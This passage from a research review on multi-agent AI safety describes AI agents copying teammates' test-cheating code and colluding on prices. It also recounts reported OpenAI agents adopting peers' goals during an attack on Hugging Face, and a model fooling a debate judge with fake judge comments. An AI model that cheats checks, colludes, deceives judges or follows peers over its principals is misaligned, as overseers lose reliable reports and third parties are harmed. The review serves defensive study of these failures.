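A more serious limit is that no honest solution could pass Vaid's tests, whereas agents doing real work would usually see honest successes too. Hu and colleagues found that such successes generally reduced cheating as agents passed code along a chain. On hard tasks, where honest successes were scarce, cheating sometimes persisted or grew after the original cheater had left. In one set of chains, the justifications accompanying the code also became more persuasive. Cheating also spread through shared memory and written plans, so keeping agents from reading one another's code would not always stop it.

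### Can honest agents stop the spread?

Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early enough. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheater's unlabelled code. That fell to 12 of 80 when an honest agent had posted a warning in the team chat, and to 2 of 80 with two warnings. In the networks, warnings kept cheating at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them.

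The same kind of warning was much less effective once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted. In a direct comparison, 82% of warned agents cheated when the cheat had that label, compared with 20% when it didn't. An honest agent's objection also had little effect when it appeared in the record instead of the chat. With the objection there, 78 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with 81 of 84 without it. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that honest agents' warnings reach the team before then.

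### Does training subordinates make agents defer to peers?

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents adopted goals from one another during their attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, although some agents refused to take part.

One possible cause is training models to act as subagents, which carry out the parts of a job that an orchestrator agent assigns them. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes this training played an important role in making agents defer to others. In its published account, OpenAI makes the somewhat different claim that the unauthorised communication probably began as a generalisation from multi-agent training.

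The explanation is plausible because an agent may have trouble telling a peer from a superior. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) notes that agents often instruct one another through the same channel that a human user would. The deference that lets an orchestrator steer and stop its subagents also lets others exploit them.

A speculative LessWrong post, *reward sacrifice in the hugging face incident may generalize*, offers another explanation. Some agents gave up their own chance of a good score to help others. The post argues that subagent training cannot explain this, because subagents do not submit their own answers and so have no score to lose. It suggests that OpenAI instead rewarded agents for their group's total score. For example, if an agent gives up 1 point so that two others gain 1 point each, its reward falls by 1 if it is based on the agent's own score, but rises by 1 if it is based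 on the group's total.

A reader defended the subagent explanation, arguing that if training rewards subagents when the orchestrator succeeds, they may learn to follow any instructions they encounter as a proxy for helping it. This proxy works while only the orchestrator gives instructions, and fails when peers start giving them too. The reader noted that agents trained on group reward should help when they expect the group to benefit, whereas agents that learned to follow instructions should help when someone tells them to. The reader saw signs of both in the incident, but did not know how OpenAI had trained the models.

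Deference is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that training had sometimes rewarded models for using unintended methods. Some agents may therefore have been inclined to cheat before they encountered other agents.

OpenAI says it is building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. This is more promising than teaching them to distrust all peers, which could make them worse at tasks like the hidden profile test. But an agent must then tell who has authority, which is difficult if every message looks like it comes from a user.

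### Evidence that spread is easy to prevent

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) give a more reassuring picture in *Mind Viruses*. They studied ideas that, once adopted, lead an agent to spread them, both in a six-agent coding team and in chains of agents that met briefly in pairs. If an idea passes to another agent with probability p at each meeting, it tends to keep spreading only when each carrier meets more than 1/p others. The threshold is two agents when p is 50% and 20 when p is 5%.

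Some ideas spread over many meetings, but a brief warning in an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune to them. The warning still worked when the researchers searched for messages that could overcome it, and warned agents often persuaded the other agent to drop the idea. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, and many ideas became diluted as agents retold them. The same search methods failed to produce an idea that spread through ordinary posts on a simulated social network, and the researchers found no idea that spread very successfully on Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents. They concluded that the risk was real but currently limited.

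Susceptibility again varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely in the chains, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anderson cites the study as evidence that such spread is currently easy to mitigate, but suggests the study may also show how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would arise and spread in real groups.

These results are compatible with Vaid's because the two studies examined different kinds of spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues mostly tested messages that openly asked agents to adopt an idea and pass it on, which a warned agent can recognise. A teammate's cheat comes with no such request, and it helps the agent pass the tests, which it is already trying to do. Vaid's agents were also told from the start not to cheat, but most GPT-5.6 Luna agents did so once they had seen a cheat succeed.

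## Do safety methods designed for one agent still work for many?

Many single-agent safety methods still help when there are many agents, but their guarantees usually assume that the other agents' behaviour stays the same. In 2019 Manheim reviewed four kinds of method: limits on optimisation, formal safety guarantees, better descriptions of the goal, and human oversight. Manheim thought these methods might reduce many multi-agent failures but not eliminate them, and that developers would always face pressure to put performance ahead of safety.

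### Limits on each agent

A satisficing agent accepts a result that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Manheim thinks this can stop an agent from exploiting others or overoptimising by accident, but it does not protect the agent from being exploited. If a shopping agent buys the first product rated at least four stars, a dishonest seller only has to get a bad product to four stars and make sure the agent sees it first.

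*Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an agent that gathers a resource and should leave what it does not need for others. The paper points out that the agent will still try to gather as much as it can if its reward merely grows more slowly past a certain amount. A firm cap avoids this problem, but caps on individual agents may not add up to a safe total. In Manheim's threshold model, the agents' shared goal improves until their combined total passes 100 units, then drops sharply. Suppose each agent has a cap of 15 and uses all of it:

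| Agents | Total | Goal, compared with the baseline | Highest safe cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | +60 | 25 |
| 6 | 90 | +90 | 16.7 |
| 7 | 105 | −105 | 14.3 |
| 20 | 300 | −300 | 5 |

If a seventh agent joins the first six and obeys the same cap of 15, a gain of 90 becomes a loss of 105. The highest safe cap is 100 divided by the number of agents, but perhaps no agent knows that number, and it can change after the designers set the cap. A designer who expects at most 20 agents could choose a cap of 5, but if only six turn up, they will gain 30 when they could have gained 100. A cap also fails if some agents ignore it. Six agents that take 15 each and one that takes 40 take 130 in total, which is over the limit of 100.

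### Quantilizers

Quantilizers limit optimisation in a different way. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes Jessica Taylor's proposal. The designer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take and how likely each one is. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks these actions by expected performance, then picks at random from the top 10%.

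A 0.1-quantilizer makes any action at most ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so expected harm is also at most ten times as high. Suppose a person is equally likely to choose any of 100 trades, one of which would crash a market. The person picks that trade 1% of the time. If it looks like the most profitable trade, a 0.1-quantilizer picks it 10% of the time and a maximiser picks it every time.

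The guarantee weakens when several agents quantilize separately. Suppose twelve people each take between 1 and 10 units in the threshold model, with every whole number equally likely. Their total averages 66 and exceeds 100 less than once in 1,000 tries. Replacing one person with a 0.1-quantilizer that prefers larger amounts raises the average only to 70.5. If such quantilizers replace all twelve people, each takes 10 and the total is always 120. Individual people often take 10, but all twelve rarely do so at once.

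The limits on individual agents multiply when the agents act independently, so two 0.1-quantilizers can make a harmful combination of actions up to 100 times as likely, and three up to 1,000 times. A designer who controls the whole group can avoid this by using one quantilizer to choose all twelve amounts together. Harmful combinations are then at most ten times as likely, and the total exceeds 100 less than once in 100 tries. Separate owners would need to agree to share one quantilizer. The limits can also multiply when one quantilizer makes a series of separate choices, and Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games.

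Delegation is another weakness. Demski and Garrabrant note that a quantilizer has no special reason to make the agents it builds quantilize too. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if doing so is very unlikely under the base distribution. That answer is less convincing now that people routinely delegate work to AI agents, because delegation would be common in a base distribution drawn from human behaviour.

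Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expresses doubt that satisficers or quantilizers will be cost-effective, because they restrict an agent's planning in every situation, including harmless ones. The theoretical case for limiting agents in some way is stronger. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. A sufficiently constrained agent can use a much cruder proxy and still improve on today's results, but constraining agents individually does not limit the combined effects of their actions.

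### Stopping early

Karwowski and colleagues proposed a more selective limit in 2023, which stops training before the true reward can start to fall. They treat the proxy and the true reward as directions and measure their disagreement as the angle between them. At 0 degrees, the two rank every strategy in the same order. The designer doesn't know the true reward but must supply an upper bound, θ, on the angle.

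At first, training can move the agent's behaviour almost directly towards higher proxy reward, which also improves any true reward close to the proxy. Later the agent reaches the limits of what it can do in that direction and has to turn aside to gain more. Once it turns far enough, some true reward within the angle θ would fall. The rule is to stop when

proxy reward gained ÷ size of the change in behaviour < sin θ × strength of the proxy reward

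If θ is 30 degrees, sin θ is 0.5, so training stops when a change in behaviour earns less than half of what the same amount of change would earn in the ideal direction.

In the researchers' small test environments, this method prevented the decline in true reward every time. It also gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any plausible true reward would fall. If the designer sets θ too low, the method may offer no protection.

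Other agents can make θ wrong after the designer has chosen it. In the threshold model with ten agents, an agent that increases its take from 9 units to 11 helps the shared goal if the others take 9 each, but harms it if they take 11 each. The agent's proxy, its own amount, therefore matches the goal perfectly in the first case and is its exact opposite in the second. A designer who measured the angle while the others were taking 9 would find no disagreement and so no reason to stop.

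### Training against the worst plausible reward

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r when an agent follows a reference policy, a known way of behaving. Many possible true rewards fit this assumption, so they train the agent to maximise its result under the worst of them.

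With rewards on a standardised scale, the improvement over the reference policy that the method can guarantee is

r × g − √(1 − r²) × u

Here g is the gain in proxy reward, and u measures changes in behaviour that the proxy does not account for. If r is 0.6, the square root is 0.8. A strategy with a proxy gain of 2 and a u of 1 then guarantees an improvement of 0.4 over the reference policy. One with a proxy gain of 3 and a u of 3 could leave the agent 0.6 worse off than that policy. This method selects the first strategy, whereas ordinary training would select the second.

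The researchers tested the method on five problems, including traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose monitoring. In the traffic problem, the proxy rewarded speed, while the true reward depended on commuting time. The method had better worst-case results than an earlier method that trains on a single proxy and penalises departures from the reference policy, and it stayed competitive on the true reward. Choosing r remains difficult. For each problem, the researchers tried several values of r and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

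The method assumes that a correlation measured under the reference policy still holds when the agent is in use, and other agents would break that assumption. In the earlier example of wind turbines, a developer's reference policy might be to put one turbine on the windiest ridge. If twenty developers all followed it exactly, the method would apply no penalty because no developer's behaviour had changed, even though the map would no longer predict their output.

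Designers could extend the method by also training against the worst plausible behaviour of other agents. This would reduce the risk but make agents more cautious. In the threshold model, preparing for up to 20 agents again results in a cap of 5, with the same loss when only six are present.

### Formal guarantees

Self-driving cars offer a partial success. In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua proposed formal rules for driving safely, including how much distance to keep from the car ahead. That distance is meant to be enough even if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can and the car behind speeds up until it responds.

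Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The car behind takes one second to respond, speeds up by 2 metres per second in that time, and then slows by 4 metres per second each second. It travels 31 metres before braking and 128 metres while braking, 159 in total. If the car ahead slows by 8 metres per second each second, it stops after about 56 metres. The car behind therefore needs a gap of about 103 metres.

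Unlike the cap of 15, this rule works for any number of cars. Each car can measure the gap ahead and keep a safe distance, so another car joining the back of the queue does not affect those in front. If every car follows the full set of rules, and the assumptions about braking and response times hold, the cars will not collide. Collisions are still possible if another driver breaks the rules, but the rules help determine who was responsible.

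Manheim notes that this approach relies on physics that engineers understand almost perfectly. Nobody has an equally reliable formula for how far a pricing program can safely move from its rivals' prices. The rules also cover only collisions. Two cars can obey every rule and still get a bad result if both take the crowded motorway when one should have taken the beach road.

When harm depends on a combination of abilities, guaranteeing that each agent is safe alone may not ensure that they are safe together. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents may be able to reach a forbidden result together even if neither can reach it alone. For example, suppose one agent can read medical records but not publish anything, and another can publish but not access the records. Neither can leak the records alone, but together they can. Spera acknowledges that security researchers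 have studied such combinations for decades.

The same framework can also be used to check a group of agents. A designer lists everything the agents can do between them, adds whatever those abilities make possible in combination, and repeats this until nothing new appears. If the final list includes a forbidden result, the group is unsafe. A computer can do this quickly, but the result is reliable only if the designer has listed the possible combinations correctly. In 900 public records of AI systems using several tools, 42.6% contained a step that needed more than one earlier ability. This suggests that such combinations are common, but doesn't show that they are often dangerous. Spera's company, Minerva CQ, sells AI systems, and a provisional patent covers the method.

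Safety methods also face a more basic limit. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no algorithm can predict, for every agent that can run arbitrary programs, whether it will run a dangerous one. For example, an agent might run a harmless program and then, if that program ever finishes, a dangerous one. Predicting what this agent will do requires predicting whether the first program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs. If memory and running time are limited, an algorithm can make the prediction, but it can take an impractical amount of computation. The proof does not rule out guarantees for agents that designers have restricted to simpler actions, such as a car that must keep its distance.

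### Better goals and human oversight

Describing the goal better would prevent many single-agent failures, but Maier and colleagues argue that it can never be enough. A trained model only approximates even a perfect objective, because its capacity and training data are limited and training stops short of the best solution.

When several agents interact, even an agent with a perfect objective needs the right information. In the threshold model, an agent that aims for the best total cannot tell whether to take 9 units or 11 if it sees only its own amount. Manheim also suggests judging an agent by its actions as well as its results, so that a robot told to move an object cannot succeed by moving the table underneath it. This works less well when each action is acceptable by itself and the harm comes from the total.

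Human oversight has a similar weakness. An inspector who checks seven agents one at a time will find that each has taken 15 units, as the rules allow, and may approve them all. Manheim adds that many systems already act too fast for people to supervise.

People can inspect a sample of the work instead. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show why such audits are necessary when an automatic check decides a model's reward. Suppose the check accepts 90 of 100 programs. The training record looks the same whether all 90 work or 30 of them fail in cases the check leaves out, so no monitor that has access only to this record can tell the difference. In experiments, including one with a language model, the researchers audited some accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, which reduced wrongly accepted answers and increased correct ones.

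Their analysis assumes that an answer is right or wrong whatever anyone else does. But a plan for one turbine can be right when an auditor checks it and wrong once nineteen other developers have built theirs. To catch such errors, auditors need to sample combined results as well as individual answers.

### Can a second agent keep the first one honest?

AI systems can do some of the checking, but having a reviewer is not enough. Coders in Shen and colleagues' teams approved one another's work without noticing that it conflicted with their own, and many of Vaid's agents copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, gives the reviewer a stronger reason to find fault because two AI systems argue before a judge and only one can win. They hoped that a judge who could not find a flaw alone could recognise it when an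 opponent pointed it out.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and earned reward if the judge believed the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that attacked the solution. The judge voted eight times, and each role's reward was its share of the votes. If six votes favoured the solution, its writer received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

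Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that seemed to come from the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained such comments. The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
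|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The gain of about 2 points lasted, which matters more than its size because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop the ordinary version before its accuracy fell.

The critic can also game the judge. With no word limit, critics wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, so the researchers limited them to between 50 and 150 words. With a weaker judge, critics invented quotations from the solution. Letting the writer reply improved the judge's decisions, although the writer also started using capital letters and accusations. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also mention a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debate raised accuracy but made reward hacking worse. Mathematics is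 a favourable test because each answer is clearly right or wrong, and it is not yet clear that debate would work as well for value judgements.

### What if the debaters agree?

Agreement between debaters is harmless when the answer is right, but it removes the judge's main source of help when the answer is wrong. The scoring rule used by Kenton and colleagues discourages deals because the debaters' two rewards from the judge always add up to 1, so any gain for one is a loss for the other. When the researchers allowed draws in early experiments, debate did no better than the judge alone, and sometimes did worse. They do not establish why, but a draw gives a critic an alternative to winning the argument.

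The rule works only if the debaters care about winning. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) warns that debate could lose its safety guarantees if the debaters acted as a single agent with its own goal. For example, if both wanted a program with a hidden fault to pass review, the critic could lose the debate on purpose. The paper suggests a way to test whether a group is acting as one agent, but does not apply it to debate.

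Copies of a model may also agree without planning to, because they miss the same mistakes. Suppose a writer makes 100 errors and an independent critic would catch 70. If the critic shares the writer's blind spot for 60 of the errors and catches 70% of the other 40, it finds only 28. Kenton and colleagues used one model for both roles and still saw a benefit, so debate can help despite shared blind spots. In early experiments with a separate critic model that did not learn during training, debate did no better than the judge alone. The researchers concluded that the critic needs to train alongside the writer.

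Agents can also give in too easily. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) studied debates in which agents discuss a question to improve their answers. Agents that scored higher for sycophancy, a tendency to agree without good reason, abandoned correct answers more often during disagreements (a correlation of 0.90). The two measures may partly overlap, since both involve giving way to others.

Some researchers want debaters to cooperate rather than compete. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) finds that competing debaters misled judges with false evidence and overconfident claims. It proposes that debaters fill gaps in each other's arguments, point out weaknesses in their own, and support their claims with quotations that a program can check. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows mathematically that a system can learn less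 well from opposed debaters than from cooperating ones. It also finds that small errors in the judge's feedback can greatly reduce accuracy.

Whether debaters should cooperate or compete depends on how much the developer trusts them. If both want the judge to reach the truth, competition gives them a reason to hide useful information. But if either might not want this, telling them to cooperate removes the safeguard that debate was meant to provide.

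Even a debate that works perfectly covers only what the judge asks about. A critic who reviews one agent's plan to take 15 units may have no objection, while a critic who sees all seven agents' plans can point out that they add up to 105 units.

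## What can economics and the study of institutions contribute?

Economists and political scientists have long studied groups whose members each act sensibly but together get a bad result. Most of their remedies leave the members as they are and change what each one gains or loses by an action. Different remedies address harm to others, poor measurement, overuse of a shared resource, and collusion.

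### Charging agents for the harm they cause

The right cap for each agent in the threshold model depends on how many agents there are. An operator could instead issue 100 permits, one for each unit of the safe total, and let agents trade them. The total then never exceeds 100, however many agents there are, because newcomers have to buy permits from the others. This only works if the operator knows the threshold and can stop agents that have no permit.

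If harm builds up gradually, the operator can charge for it. An external cost is a loss that an agent's action causes to others. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing such actions by the amount of that loss. In the earlier example of a shared data link, each of x users gets 12 − x. A sixth user gets 6 but costs each of the other five 1, so it pays 5 and keeps 1. A seventh would get 5 and pay 6, so it stays out, and the group reaches its highest possible total. Each user keeps

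(12 − x) − (x − 1) = 13 − 2x

which is exactly its difference reward. Unlike difference rewards, a charge only requires control of the resource, so it can apply to agents with different owners.

Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, trained a separate "tax planner" program to set charges and subsidies for a group of learning agents. The planner's input includes every agent's actions, and its reward is the group's total reward, so nobody has to calculate external costs by hand. One test was Cleanup, a game in which agents collect apples that grow only if some agents clean a river. Groups with the planner earned more in total than groups trained with earlier methods.

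Hua and colleagues define the ideal charge as the fall in the group's total payoff when one agent departs from the best joint plan. This is not quite the external cost. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator lowers the total from 6 to 5, so the ideal charge would be 1. But the defector gains 2, so it would still be better off defecting. The external cost is the other player's loss of 3, and a charge of that size would be enough to make cooperation the better choice.

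A charge also has to affect what the agent does. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) objects that financial incentives rely on self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack, and that giving agents self-interest might make them harder to align. It adds that agents often fail because they lack competence, which financial incentives can't fix. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that an incentive has no effect unless the agent factors it into its decisions. A developer can include the charge in training, or tell the agent to maximise profit after charges. Otherwise the charge works only through the owner, who gets the bill and may then change the agent.

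### When only part of the work can be measured

Charges work only if someone can measure the harm. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked how an employer should pay for a job that is only partly measurable. They found that the harder a task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be for other tasks that compete with it for the worker's time.

Suppose a programmer writes features, which the employer can count, and checks for hidden faults, which the employer cannot observe. Each unit of either is worth 6. The programmer does some of both for a fixed salary, but every two extra units of feature work crowd out one unit of checking. The table applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to this case. "Burden" is how much the extra work costs the programmer in effort:

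| Bonus per feature unit | Feature units | Checking units | Value of the work | Extra burden | Value minus burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 72 | 24 | 48 |

If the job consisted only of features, the best bonus would be 6, the full value of a unit. Here that bonus puts an end to checking and does no better than a fixed salary. When the employer can measure features perfectly, the best bonus is

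value of a feature unit − (value of a checking unit × checking units lost per feature unit gained)

or 6 − (6 × 0.5) = 3. If a unit of checking were worth 12, the best bonus would be 0.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider tasks that compete for exactly the same hours. Any bonus for the measured task then stops all work on the unmeasured one, so a fixed wage is best if the unmeasured task is essential. This depends on their assumption that people do some useful work without incentive pay. A language model's nearest equivalent to that willingness is probably the good habits it has already learned, and the equivalent of a smaller bonus is lighter training on the score.

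In a well-known case, the bank Wells Fargo judged branch managers daily on sales. Some managers opened accounts without customers' knowledge, as Holmström (2016) recounts in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*. These accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI. They prove that an agent with limited resources will put too little effort into any quality that its evaluation leaves out, as long as the evaluation influences what it does. They therefore call reward hacking inevitable, but their proof does not establish how much harm it does. Suppose an agent divides 100 units of effort between two equally important qualities, each worth the square root of the effort spent on it, and only one counts towards its score. The total value is 0.1% below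 the best possible if the score determines 10% of the agent's priorities, and 23% below if it determines 90%.

Wang and Huang also expect the problem to grow as agents get more tools, because tools can go wrong in combination. If each tool and each pair of tools needs its own check, ten tools need 55 checks and twenty need 210. A developer who can run five checks per tool covers 50 of the 55 with ten tools, but only 100 of the 210 with twenty. The number of pairs of agents grows in the same way, although the paper analyses only one agent.

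The multitask problem can arise with a single agent, but a group can make it worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that rewarding people for their own projects draws effort away from teamwork if nobody can tell who contributed what to the team. Holmström adds that comparing people who work together can damage cooperation or lead to collusion.

Their theory also suggests dividing work so that one worker does everything that is easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another does the rest, with weak ones. Developers can easily divide work between AI agents, but in the consulting teams that Shen and colleagues studied, agents with narrow jobs often lost sight of the whole task. The employer can also restrict what workers do instead of paying them more. Holmström sees many bureaucratic rules as a substitute for incentives where performance is hard to measure, and limits on an AI agent's tools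 could serve the same purpose.

### Looking after a shared resource

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems that communities had managed for generations, often without either private ownership or state control. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom identified eight features that the lasting arrangements tended to share:

| Design principle | What it would require with AI agents |
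|---|---|
| Clear limits on the resource and on who may use it | A way to identify agents and keep others out |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Limits based on how fast the resource recovers |
| Users can take part in changing the rules | A limit on copies, so that one owner cannot create a majority |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | Records that link each action to an agent |
| Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offences | Lasting identity and a record of past offences |
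| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | A person or system that all the owners accept |
| Outside authorities respect users' right to organise | Legal rights, which owners have and agents lack |
| Large systems have several layers of organisation | Agreements between platforms |

Rising penalties depend on recognising repeat offenders. Suppose an agent gains 5 from each offence, receives a warning for the first and is fined 20 for the second. An agent that returns under a new name after every warning gains 5 each time and never pays the fine. People can do this too, but not easily in a village where everyone knows them. A developer can copy or rename an agent at almost no cost.

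Penalties could apply to the owner instead, because people and companies have lasting legal identities. A platform could also take a deposit of 20 for each new agent and keep it if the agent leaves after an offence. Making reputation reliable is harder, because a developer can replace the model behind a trusted agent overnight, whereas a farmer who has kept to the rules for 20 years will probably keep to them next year.

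The earlier experiment, in which agents drained a shared electricity reserve, lacked most of Ostrom's principles. The agents could not penalise anyone or change the rules, so we can learn little from it about whether AI agents could look after a resource under better institutions. Ostrom's cases don't settle this either, since they all involve people, and she did not present the principles as a guarantee of success.

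### Can rules make agents tell the truth?

To allocate a resource well, an authority usually needs to know how much each agent values it, but agents may lie. Mechanism design is the study of rules and payments that lead self-interested agents to a desired collective result. The second-price auction described earlier is a simple successful example.

Gibbard's 1973 theorem, which Manheim cited, limits what such rules can do without payments. It is usually called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem because Mark Satterthwaite also published a proof in 1975. Suppose a finite group of voters can rank the options in any order, without ties, and a rule picks one winner from the reported rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win, and no voter can ever get a result it prefers by misreporting its ranking, then the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that the same voter always gets its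 favourite of those options, whatever the others report.

For example, nine agents vote on three projects, and the project with the most first-choice votes wins. Four agents rank them A, B, C, three rank them B, A, C, and two rank them C, B, A. If they all vote honestly, A wins with four votes. But the last two prefer B to A, and if they put B first, B wins with five.

The theorem shows that some voter can sometimes gain by lying, but not how often. It also stops applying if a designer can drop one of its conditions. With only two options, no voter can gain by lying under majority rule. A rule can also remove the incentive to lie when preferences follow a simple pattern, such as each agent wanting a room to be as close as possible to its own ideal temperature. If three agents want 18, 20 and 25 degrees and the rule picks the median, the room is set to 20, and the third agent cannot raise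 it by asking for 40. If the rule used the average, the same lie would raise the temperature from 21 to 26.

Payments are another option. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism asks agents for their values, picks the option with the highest reported total, and charges each agent the loss that its presence causes the others. This is an external-cost charge based on reported values. No single agent can gain by lying, but several agents acting together can. For example, if two bidders in a second-price auction value an item at 10 and 7 and bid those amounts, the first wins and pays 7. If one owner controls both, it can have the second bidder bid 1, so that the first pays only 1.

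Honest reports can still lead to a bad result if an agent is pursuing a faulty proxy. Suppose a delivery agent is scored only on speed and values a loading slot at 10, but its owner would value the slot at 4 because rushing breaks parcels. An auction that rewards honesty will give the slot to this agent rather than to a rival that values it at 7.

The total that the mechanism maximises is also a proxy. If a charge or auction left out the pollution in the earlier example, it would bring in too many users, just as difference rewards did.

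### Breaking up collusion

Competition authorities have tools for when sellers cooperate against buyers. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, group these into five types and look for an equivalent of each for AI agents:

| Human tool | Version for AI agents | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Reduce rewards, remove tools or exclude agents from the market | It may be unclear which agent or training choice caused the collusion, and a banned agent can return slightly changed |
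| Leniency and whistleblowing | Spare the first agent to report, or pay watchdog agents | False reports, retaliation, and agents that take turns colluding and confessing |
| Monitoring and auditing | Keep logs, use overseer agents and audit at random | Similar models may act alike without colluding, and agents may hide messages |
| Market design | Use sealed offers, delay information and mix different models | Limits on communication also block useful cooperation |
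| Governance | Separate overseers from operators, deploy in stages and let people shut agents down | Agents act too fast and too often for people to review everything |

Leniency can give companies a strong reason to reveal a cartel. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for a long-running cartel. MAN, which had revealed it, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. But a company that confesses knows it joined a cartel. As Idowu and colleagues point out, a pricing program that has learned to keep prices high may have no internal notion of collusion to report.

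Banerjee (2023) proposes a way to break up collusion between pricing programs that relies on price changes instead of confessions. The competition authority promises to make up the revenue lost by the first program that cuts its price, but only if the others then cut theirs to punish it. Each program then has a reason to cut first. In theory, prices fall at once and the authority never has to pay. The authority still has to know which prices are collusive.

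Idowu and colleagues cite evidence for some of the tools but ran no experiments themselves. In a simulation by Chica and colleagues, learning programs colluded less as the penalty for high prices grew, and almost stopped colluding when the penalty was large. Keppo and colleagues found less collusion among language models when there were more agents and the models were more varied.

Some of the remedies conflict. Sellers find it easier to collude when they can see one another's prices, so competition authorities sometimes restrict that information. But people who share a fishery need to see one another's catches to enforce limits on fishing. Rules that stop agents from communicating could also stop them from reporting a cartel.

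A collusion detector is itself a proxy, and Idowu and colleagues warn that agents may learn to evade it. If an agent loses reward whenever a detector finds identical prices, it can learn to vary its prices by a few cents while keeping them high.

### Enforced rules against written instructions

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment should be treated partly as a problem of mechanism design. Because a capable agent may try to work around an instruction, the paper proposes that developers create conditions in which following the rules is the agent's best choice. A companion paper, also titled *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), reports an experiment that compared enforced rules with written instructions.

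The experiment simulated a Cournot market, in which sellers choose quantities and the price falls as total output rises. Two language-model agents each ran a firm, with instructions to maximise its long-run profit. Each firm could make two products and had a cost advantage in one of them. The agents could see past prices, quantities and profits and could keep notes, but could not talk to each other. Lin and colleagues had earlier found that such agents divide the market, with each firm concentrating on one product.

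The researchers compared three conditions:

- Ungoverned: the agents had no rules against collusion.
- Constitutional: the prompt banned coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production to raise prices. It said that the firms might be monitored, but nothing happened if they broke the rules.
- Institutional: a program looked for signs of collusion and applied published penalties. These began with a warning and rose to fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Persistent offenders could face suspension. Firms could also earn credits by improving, and every round they received a notice of their status.

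The program never changed a firm's production decision. It relied on deterrence, which should work if

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ profit from colluding

If collusion earns an extra $100 a round and the chance of a penalty is 25%, the penalty must cost at least $400.

To measure collusion, the researchers calculated how each firm would produce if it simply made its best response to the other. They then measured how much more the firms specialised, and how much more one firm dominated each product, than in this competitive benchmark. The results gave each run a tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). They tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs, with 15 runs per pair in each condition:

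| Result over 90 runs | Ungoverned | Constitutional | Institutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Dominance of one firm, above benchmark | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Specialisation, above benchmark | 137% | 125% | 27% |

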